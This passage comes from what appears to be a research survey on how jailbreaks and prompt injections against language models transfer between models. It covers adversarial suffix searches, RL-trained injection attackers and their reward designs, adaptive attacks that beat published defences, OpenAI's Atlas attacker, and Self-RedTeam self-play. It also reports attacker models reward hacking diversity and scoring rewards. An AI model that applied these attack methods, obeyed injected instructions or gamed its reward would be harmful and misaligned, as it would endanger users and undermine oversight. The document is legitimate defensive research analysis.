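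The table only partly supports this. Suffixes from Vicuna alone worked about as well on PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5, although Vicuna had not learned from PaLM-2. This is partly because each attempt produced eight answers. The team also searched for suffixes using open models trained on Claude's answers, and those suffixes worked better than others on closed models. But that result averages several closed models, so it doesn't show that Claude in particular became easier to attack.

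Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) later tested the idea more directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. In each of three pairs of open models from different families, they trained one model (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse, and never gave the teacher harmful prompts. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred to the teacher more often than before this training. Suffixes from a new GCG search on the student also transferred better.

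This is the strongest evidence that distillation is a cause of transfer, because the researchers distilled the models themselves and transfer rose. It also suggests that an outsider could use a closed model's ordinary answers to train a better practice target, though the experiment used only open models as teachers.

Angell and colleagues think the harmless answers matter because they make the two models represent text in similar ways. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The team measured similarity by giving both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and finding, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. The more of these neighbours the models shared, the higher their similarity score. Distilling a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model into a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised their score from 0.28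 to 0.42, where 1 means all neighbours are shared.

Before trying distillation, the team compared 20 open models using 33 kinds of jailbreak. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. The same was true of some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems helpful but not necessary for transfer.

Other researchers have looked at what a suffix does inside a model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, produced 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They built on earlier work that found a "refusal direction", v, by averaging a model's internal activity over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Adding v makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely.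 The push of a suffix is how far it moves the activity a back along this direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{push}} = \langle a_{\text{request}},\, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}},\, v\rangle$$

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests they had not been made for in all four models. Similarity in meaning between requests mattered much less. When the team changed the search to favour a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This suggests that a larger push helps cause success, though the gain is small in absolute terms.

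Suffixes from Llama 3.2 also transferred to a Qwen model better than Qwen's transferred to Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was the harder target, so a suffix strong enough to overcome its refusals may have been more than strong enough for Qwen. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

The evidence that shared training data causes transfer is more circumstantial. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), a forerunner of GCG, found strings that transferred between models, but those models were trained on the same dataset. Zou and colleagues argued that some transfer may be normal between any models trained on similar sources, because their suffixes had some effect even on chatbots that probably differed a lot from Vicuna.

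Newer results also show attacks carrying over between models in one family. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to indirect prompt injections against AI agents. They searched for attacks on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and kept the cases that worked. Injections made to work across many tasks succeeded in 47.5% of attempts on that model, 36.0% on a Qwen model eight times as large, and 29.6% on one with 235 billion parameters. Size alone gave limited protection, but models in one family usually share their design, safety training and data, so this result can't show which of these matters most.

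### Failures to transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the GCG search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The suffixes worked on some of the open models, but on three (versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling) they produced no additional harmful answers on average.

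The developers of the resistant models had all used preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, as Vicuna had, were much easier to attack. Searching for suffixes directly on the resistant models did not help much either. These suffixes often failed even on the model they came from, and they did not transfer reliably between two sizes of Llama 2.

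Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also used it on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations may explain that exception. The failed transfers between resistant models also limit what one can conclude from the Llama 3.2 result. A suffix developed on one resistant model may work well on a less resistant model but fail on another resistant one.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count successes. Meade and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether an answer was harmful, while earlier work often looked for stock phrases. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that checking only how an answer begins consistently overstates success. The suffix search optimizes for compliant openings, so a model can appear to comply and then write nothing useful. In another test, *Safeguarding Efficacy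 in Large Language Models* (2025) measured transfer rates of 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4, well below the 2023 figures.

Attacks through images failed more consistently. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined more than 40 models that accept images and text. Images optimised to jailbreak some of these models rarely worked on others, with partial success only between models that started from identical parameters.

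In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) use two simple networks to illustrate their explanation for the difference between text and images. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes the output w·φ(x). The second stores the same information in different coordinates, Q⁻¹φ(x), and reads it with adjusted weights, Qᵀw. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

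An attack that changes the input therefore does the same damage to both. An attack that adds δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w·δ, but the second's by

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

The best attack on the first network has an equal effect on the second only if the two networks' coordinates line up. If the coordinates are related by a random rotation, the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is about √(2/πH), where H is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, that is about 1.2%.

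All language models take text as input. In the vision-language models that Gupta and colleagues studied, a separate component converts a picture into internal values and feeds them to the language model, so an image attack acts more like a change to the internal representation. Each model has its own converter, and the converted pictures differ between models.

Experimental results on language models are mostly consistent with this account. Attacks that the team made by optimising internal values directly, without requiring them to correspond to any text, rarely transferred between independently developed models. They did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model, whose representations had stayed almost the same through further training. Text suffixes could transfer between vision-language models, but their success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, so a shared input format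 makes transfer possible but not reliable.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that their attacks on internal values were unstable. They also tested only one common design of vision-language model, so the explanation may not cover models that process images and text together from the start.

### Training on suffixes, and newer models

The 2023 paper proposed using its suffix search, GCG, in adversarial training. In the minimax formula, GCG would perform the inner step by searching for the suffix most likely to make the current model comply with a harmful request. The outer step would train the model to refuse harmful requests followed by that suffix and to keep answering ordinary requests.

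This takes far more computation than the same procedure for images. One search of 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step, requires 256,000 evaluations for one request on one model. Hofer and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each injection aimed at one task, and almost 22 hours for one meant to work across many tasks, even though their target models were small. A developer would have to repeat such searches throughout training, as the model changes.

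*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a study by Howe and colleagues concluded that an attacker gains more from additional computation than a defender gains from additional adversarial training. The computation needed to search for attacks is one reason to train an attacker model by reinforcement learning instead.

*AnchorRep* tries to stop attacks from transferring by training models so that their representations move apart. It concludes from its experiments that suffixes work across many requests because of insufficient safety training rather than a fundamental property of the models. Angell and colleagues instead see jailbreaks as exploiting a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and recommend separate classifiers to check inputs and outputs. The two studies looked at different kinds of transfer, across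 requests and across models, so both could be partly right.

Leading models from 2025 resisted transferred suffixes well. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, injections from the small Qwen model succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat weaker, with a 7.7% success rate for injections meant to work across many tasks. These results concern prompt injections, so they aren't directly comparable with the jailbreak rates from 2023. Outsiders can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the model and how much from filters around it.

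A model with a low transfer rate can still be vulnerable to attack suffixes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports successful searches on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where the attacker could use the model's own gradients. Some of a closed model's protection therefore depends on keeping its parameters secret.

Attackers who could query GPT-5 did better, even without access to its parameters. Hofer and colleagues had another language model write injections in plain English and revise them based on GPT-5's responses. These injections succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but for 30% of the tasks, at least one of four independent runs succeeded.

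## Attacker models trained against fixed language models

Hofer and colleagues used a language model with fixed parameters to write injections against GPT-5, so the attacker carried nothing it learned from one task to the next. Reinforcement learning can let an attacker learn across tasks by updating its parameters after successes and failures.

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train attackers against fixed language models since at least 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained attackers that beat the built-in defences of commercial models. They trained these attackers mostly against fixed targets.

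### Learning when almost every attempt fails

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attacker model trained to write indirect prompt injections. The researchers started from an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters and gave it goals such as unlocking the user's front door. For each goal, the attacker writes a text, which the researchers insert into the output of a tool (a program that an AI agent can call). The target model reads this output while working on a user's task. The attacker earns a reward of 1 if a script finds that the target took the intended action with the right details, and 0 otherwise, so training requires only black-box access to the target.

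The attacker learns through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It writes eight injections for the same goal, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for injection i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the eight rewards differ. Training makes injections with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If only one of the eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4. If all eight fail, they all score zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group.

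Against a well-defended target, nearly every group consists entirely of failed attempts. Before training, the attacker succeeded 25% of the time against an undefended Llama model. At that rate, about 90% of groups contain at least one success. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in none of 100 test scenarios. Even if its true success rate were one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups would contain a success. When Wen and colleagues applied GRPO without changes, the attacker's success rate reached about 60% against the Llama model but stayed near zero against defended models.

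Training on the easy Llama model first and then switching to a harder target did not work either, because the attacker had overfitted to the easy one. Partway through the easy training, however, some of its injections had also worked on a defended model. The team therefore trained the attacker on an easy and a hard target at the same time, with partial credit:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attack works on both targets} \\ \alpha & \text{if it works only on the hard target} \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if it works only on the easy target} \\ 0 & \text{if it works on neither} \end{cases}$$

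The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Early in training, nearly all the reward comes from the easy target, which lets the attacker learn to write working injections. A few of these also fool the hard target, and because they receive more reward, training gradually favours them. Without this partial credit, the attacker learned much more slowly and ended up weaker.

Wen and colleagues also removed a term that normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning. Developers use this term to preserve a chatbot's general abilities, which an attacker model doesn't need.

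### What RL-Hammer achieved

The table shows how often each version of the attacker succeeded in 100 test scenarios. Bold marks a target that the version trained against. Every trained version also trained against the easy Llama model.

| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
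| Easy Llama model only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | **98%** | 1% | 56% | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 63% | **72%** | 18% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | **92%** | 10% | 17% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | **77%** | 45% |

Attackers also reached 98% against the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B, 92% against GPT-5-mini and 83% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they trained on those models. Meta-SecAlign is a pair of open models that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The paper's text claims at least 80% on every target, but its results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are slightly below that.

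The attackers' success against models they weren't trained on varied widely. The attacker trained on GPT-4o did well against Gemini and Meta-SecAlign-70B, but no attacker trained on another model got above 1% against GPT-5. Even the one trained on GPT-5-mini, from the same family, scored 0%. The GPT-5 attacker did well against GPT-4o. This fits the pattern from suffix attacks, which carried over more easily from a hard target to an easier one. But the target's difficulty can't be the only factor, because the GPT-4o attacker beat the GPT-5 attacker against both Gemini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

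These tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark that favours the attacker because the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark where the agent has many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the attacks failed because of the agents' own limits. Even when given the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%.

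### One trick, repeated

RL-Hammer's attackers suffered from mode collapse. Each tended to settle on a single pattern, such as wrapping every goal in the same polite or commanding sentences. Separate training runs found different patterns, so the method could still produce variety. When an attacker has settled on one pattern, its general skill differs little from a single prompt that transfers, because its owner could often discard the model and reuse the same sentences, as Wen and colleagues point out.

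The team tried to fix this by adding a reward for variety, but the attacker learned to earn it without changing strategy, an example of reward hacking. When the reward measured differences in wording, the attacker changed capitalization and swapped words. When it measured differences in meaning, the attacker put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection.

A developer who trains a defender against an attacker model with mode collapse may fix one weakness and leave others untouched. The collapse matters less to someone attacking a system, because one working pattern is enough until the defender is trained to resist it.

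Training RL-Hammer takes many queries. Wen and colleagues trained it for 40 rounds on 310 examples, with eight injections per example in each round. This comes to about 99,000 injections, each tested on at least two models. The attacker model fit on a single server with H200 graphics processors. They note that sending so many hostile queries could get an outsider banned.

### Getting more out of each query

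Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, introduced AutoInject, which gives the attacker useful feedback even when every attempt fails. The method keeps the best injection so far, x*, and has a second language model judge whether a new candidate x is more likely to succeed. The reward combines this judgement with the actual results:

$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{attack}} + \beta\, r_{\text{user}} + \gamma\, P(x \succ x^{*})$$

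The term r_attack is 1 if the target carries out the attacker's goal, and r_user is 1 if it also completes the user's task, which makes the attack harder to notice. P is the second model's probability that the new candidate is better. The weights α and β stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The weight γ falls from 0.8 to 0.1 over the first half of the query budget, so the comparisons count most before the attacker has had any real success.

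AutoInject's attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters and writes a short suffix that follows a fixed, hand-written injection. It starts over for each pair of user task and attack goal, so it resembles a search more than RL-Hammer does. Each pair takes up to 260 queries and about 1.5 hours on one desktop graphics card, and most of that time is spent waiting for the target to respond.

On the full AgentDojo benchmark, AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. The best hand-written templates succeeded on 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6%. AutoInject could make practice attempts on each pair before the final count, so its rates aren't comparable with RL-Hammer's rates on unseen scenarios.

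Chen and colleagues also tested how much the training contributed. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the success rate against GPT-5-nano fell from 36.6% to 19.4% when they froze the attacker's parameters, and to 25.0% when they removed the comparisons. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies its best attempts, reached 13.9% with the same number of queries. Against GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, the frozen attacker succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the full method. Training seems worthwhile mainly when the target is hard to attack.

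In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a reusable attacker, as Wen and colleagues had, but changed how it learns from rare successes. They found that standard GRPO failed against Meta-SecAlign-8B because the attacker settled on the few injections that happened to work and stopped exploring, and because the many failures outweighed the few successes in each update.

PISmith rewards more varied output when the attacker's choices become too predictable, and increases this reward while successes are rare. It also multiplies the score of each successful injection by

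$$w = 1 + 4\,(1 - 2\bar r) \qquad \text{when } \bar r < 0.5,$$

where r̄ is the share of attempts that succeeded. If 10% succeed, each success counts 4.2 times as much as usual. Once half succeed, the extra weight disappears.

Averaged over 13 benchmarks, PISmith succeeded in 87% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for standard GRPO. Removing the reward for variety cut PISmith's rate to 9%, and removing the extra weight cut it to 57%.

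Some of this success came from the researchers, whose prompt to the attacker already suggested how to disguise an injection. Many of the goals were also fairly simple, such as making the target add an advertisement or report a false error. On AgentDojo, where the agent must choose the right tool and fill in the details, PISmith succeeded in 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano.

### How far the attacks carried over

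The three methods differ in what they require and in what their owner can reuse:

| | RL-Hammer | AutoInject | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of attacker | 8 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 4 billion |
| Access | Queries to the target and an easier model | Queries to the target; the main tests also reveal whether the user's task succeeded | Queries to the target |
| Training cost | About 99,000 injections in the original set-up | Up to 260 queries per pair of tasks | 15,000 queries on the 13 benchmarks |
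| Reusable result | Attacker model, often one pattern | Suffix for an injection | Attacker model |

Chen and colleagues regard RL-Hammer's use of an easier model as a strong assumption because attackers rarely have access to the target system. But the easier model was a separate open model that anyone can download, so using it mainly makes the attack more expensive rather than requiring privileged access.

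To test transfer, Chen and colleagues trained suffixes on GPT-5-nano and used them unchanged on other models. Across eight varied task pairs, the suffixes succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini. In another test, with one attack goal and 16 banking tasks, they succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap between the two Gemini results suggests that the choice of tasks strongly affects transfer, and eight pairs are too few for a reliable average. In the eight-pair test, Gemini also completed only 6.7% of the users' tasks instead of 50%, so many users would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

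RL-Hammer did worse in most of these comparisons, but it was limited to 3,900 queries, a small fraction of what its original training used. The comparison shows that AutoInject can produce transferable suffixes with few queries, but it is weak evidence of how well a fully trained RL-Hammer attacker would have done.

PISmith's attacker trained on 100 examples from one question-answering benchmark and then succeeded on 12 others, including tasks with much longer documents. When Yin and colleagues added training tasks from a second agent benchmark, its success rate against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52% with a single attempt and from 38% to 75% with ten. The earlier low rate was therefore due partly to narrow training and partly to GPT-5-nano's defences.

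Most of the targets in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports a test on newer models, in which researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters against GPT-5.6-Terra, using a curriculum (a planned order of training tasks). Without further training, the Qwen model then had a higher single-attempt success rate than a static attack on all six new targets. Static attacks often score near zero on recent models, so beating one can be easy. Still, the Qwen model's attacks transferred more consistently than RL-Hammer's, which supports the paper's conclusion that an attacker may not need direct access to the model behind an application.

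### Breaking twelve published defences

How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on who tests it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the team argued that most developers had tested only on fixed lists of old attacks or with weak automated searches.

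Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack, and for each defence they chose those they expected to work best. The first was a gradient search like the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, and the second trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising injections, and in the fourth, people attacked by hand. The table gives results for the automated attacks.

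| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Rewriting search | Above 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | Rewriting search | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Rewriting search | Above 90% |
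| | PIGuard | Rewriting search | 71% |
| Test unknown to the attacker | MELON | Rewriting search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

For comparison, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether outside text has made a model abandon a secret test task. The trained attacker got past this check and redirected the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy.

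These attackers had advantages that many outsiders would lack. The team gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the method section of each defence's paper. The attacker's reward also used the probabilities that the target assigned to particular words, which many commercial services don't reveal. Each training session allowed five attempts with feedback, and the team ran 32 sessions per example. These conditions are reasonable for testing whether a defence is sound, but the success rates don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

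The attacker's effort also affects the measured success rate. AutoInject succeeded on only 21.9% of pairs against Meta-SecAlign-70B, while Nasr and colleagues reported 96% against Meta-SecAlign. AutoInject was tested only on the hardest AgentDojo tasks, and it used a small attacker model and 260 queries per pair. According to Chen and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues used a much more capable model and 800 queries. A developer who had seen only the AutoInject result could have greatly overestimated the defence.

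The automated attacks could also exploit the scoring. While attacking StruQ, the trained attacker learned to repeat a string many times because this made the target more likely to echo it. That earned a high score but was little evidence of whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure their reported successes did not come from such flaws.

For the human attacks, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. Together, they beat every challenge. On a selected subset of defences and tasks, they succeeded in 100% of scenarios, compared with 69% for the rewriting search. A defence can therefore survive an automated attack and still have weaknesses that people will find. However, the comparison is between the combined efforts of hundreds of people and a single automated method, so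 it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search.

Other results suggest that a stronger defence might make a model worse at its ordinary tasks. Yin and colleagues tested seven defences on a Qwen model. Without a defence, the model completed 74% of its ordinary tasks, and PISmith succeeded in 92% of single attempts. Two defences lowered the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model then completed only 63% of its ordinary tasks with one and 55% with the other. With the other five, it completed at least 66%, but PISmith still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

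A different approach is to limit what an injection can do. Chen and colleagues describe systems in which an agent commits to its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't change the plan. The drawback is that the agent can't respond to what it finds. They also noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo doesn't allow for. Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions may therefore be a useful defence, though they did not measure how well it works.

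Some researchers now include trained attackers in their tests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), for example, trains a separate attacker against each defended model.

### The attacker OpenAI built for Atlas

Developers can train stronger attackers than outsiders, because they have more computing power and can see more of their own models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained against the agent in the Atlas browser. The agent can read web pages and emails, and can click and type on the user's behalf, so a successful injection could make it send a message or transfer money.

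OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train one of its most capable language models as the attacker. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across the injection. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. The attacker can repeat this several times before submitting a final version.

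RL-Hammer gets feedback only on whether each injection worked. The record from OpenAI's simulator includes the agent's reasoning, so it can show where an attack went wrong, for example if the agent read the injected instruction but decided that the user had not asked for it. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outside users and describes its own access to it as an advantage over external attackers.

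In one example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on the task, the agent read the email, treated its hidden instructions as the user's, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI says the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks caused simpler failures. It also reports attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. This is some evidence that the attacker did more than copy known attacks, but OpenAI's post gives no success rates and no count of the new strategies.

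When the attacker discovers a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it, focusing on the attacks that currently work. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the agent's instructions and other safeguards. OpenAI then runs its best attacker against the updated system and repeats the process. One round produced a new version of the agent, which OpenAI had released to all Atlas users by the time of the December 2025 post. OpenAI can also add techniques used by real attackers to this process.

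Without success rates from before and after retraining, outsiders can't judge how much safer each round made Atlas. The Go experiments give reason for caution, because defenders learned to beat known attackers and then lost to new ones. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account, and to check carefully before approving actions such as purchases.

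## One model trained to attack and defend

OpenAI trained its Atlas attacker as a separate model. In Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, a single language model writes attacks and responds to them, and training updates the same parameters for both roles. The developer needs memory for only one model, and every improvement in defence immediately changes what the attacker has to beat. But the model that the developer releases as a safe assistant has also been trained to write attacks.

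### How Self-RedTeam works

Each round starts with a seed, a plain prompt that may be harmful or harmless. The model first rewrites the seed using the attacker's instructions. It should disguise a harmful seed while keeping its aim, or make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The model then answers the new prompt using the defender's instructions. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, without access to its reasoning from the other role.

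A second model, WildGuard, acts as judge. It decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. From these three labels comes the defender's reward:

$$R_D = \pm\, r_{\text{harm}} \pm r_{\text{refusal}}$$

The first term is positive when the answer is harmless. The second is positive when the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative when it answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one. The attacker's reward for the exchange is −R_D, so it can win by drawing out a harmful answer or provoking a needless refusal. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything.

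Both roles also earn a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns one for preserving whether each seed is harmful or harmless. Because training the two roles pushes the same parameters in opposite directions, Liu and colleagues compare each reward only with others from the same role, and they found this critical. They also train on ordinary conversations, with answers written by the original model, to preserve the model's general ability.

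### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a version of that Llama model with its refusals removed. Each run took about two to four hours on four H200 processors. The table shows results before and after training. The harmful prompts are existing jailbreaks from two test sets, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, and the harmless prompts look suspicious. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a length limit.

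| Model | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 63.4% → 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 74.3% → 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 80.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 77.3% → 69.3% |
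| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% | – |

Every model became safer, but the headline claim of improvements "up to 95%" makes the method look more effective than it is. That figure matches the Llama model's results on plain harmful requests, where harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, but all four models with IFEval results became worse at following instructions.

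To see what self-play added, the team trained other copies only as defenders, on fixed prompts. The self-play models did better on WildJailbreak at every size. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the failure rate was 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% without. Results on HarmBench were mixed. On DAN, a set of prompts telling the model to act as a character without rules, self-play was very slightly worse for all four models that had started with their refusals intact. The seeds also came from WildJailbreak, though from a different part of the dataset, and self-play gave the model 50% more training examples. The benefit of training against an attacker that keeps changing therefore looks real, but smaller than it appears from the WildJailbreak results alone.

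The evidence on diversity is stronger, although the revised paper lowers the gain from 21.8% to 17.8%. The team also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker with a fixed opponent wrapped the request in a detailed story 86% of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time. But this count doesn't show which tactics get past defences that stop the others.

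### A guarantee of safety at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither role can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof uses a simplified game in which an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns at least 0, and a refusal earns 0. The attacker's goal is to minimize the defender's average reward, V.

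Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. Since the attacker is already doing as well as it can, V must be −1 or lower. But the defender could refuse everything and get 0:

$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\le\; -1 \;<\; 0 \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^{\text{refuse}})$$

Here π_A* and π_D* are the equilibrium strategies. If such a prompt existed, the defender would gain by switching to refusal, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium. Therefore no such prompt can exist.

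The argument assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models sample their answers at random. Suppose there is a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never sends, and the defender would answer it harmfully one time in three, scoring −1, and safely otherwise, scoring 0.5. The defender's average score on that prompt is zero. If it also averages zero on the attacker's usual prompts, the attacker gains nothing by switching to this one, so the harmful answers can survive at equilibrium. The guarantee would still hold if safe answers to such prompts could never score above zero.

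The real training game also has rewards for format and staying faithful to the seed. Liu and colleagues treat these as limits on the strategies each role may use, and say the proof then applies unchanged. But one limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless prompts, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy the proof relies on. The proof would need another fallback, such as a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones, but telling those apart under attack is the skill that training is supposed to produce.

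The team says the theorem doesn't guarantee that training gets near an equilibrium. During training, the defender's answers to its own attacker became almost always harmless, but the finished models still gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. The attacker had apparently stopped finding attacks that would still have worked.

In the proof, the attacker can choose any prompt, but the trained attacker can only rewrite a given seed in a single message, and training penalises it for writing too differently from the original model. This limits the attacks it can find. The trained Qwen models also remained vulnerable to longer conversations. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages, succeeded against them in 62% to 80% of cases, compared with 76% to 88% before training.

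The guarantee also covers only what the judge rates as safe. If WildGuard misses some kind of harmful answer, the defender can keep giving it without penalty. Most of the improvement, but not all, held up when the judge was changed. To check whether the models had merely learned to produce answers that WildGuard rates as safe, Liu and colleagues trained one with a different judge and tested it with WildGuard, and it did slightly better on most measures. Paulus and colleagues later tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o as judge. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% to 41.1%, but on DAN they stayed at 36.3%, where Liu and colleagues had reported a large drop.

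### Can a model attack itself hard enough?

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, accept the theorem but argue that it guarantees too little. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer can earn more reward than a refusal, refusing everything is a best response. The attacker can't push a refusing defender's reward below zero, so both roles are at equilibrium even though the model is useless. In another equilibrium, an ideal defender refuses harmful requests and helps with everything else. Against an attacker that sends only harmful prompts, the two defenders earn the same reward, so the game doesn't distinguish between them.

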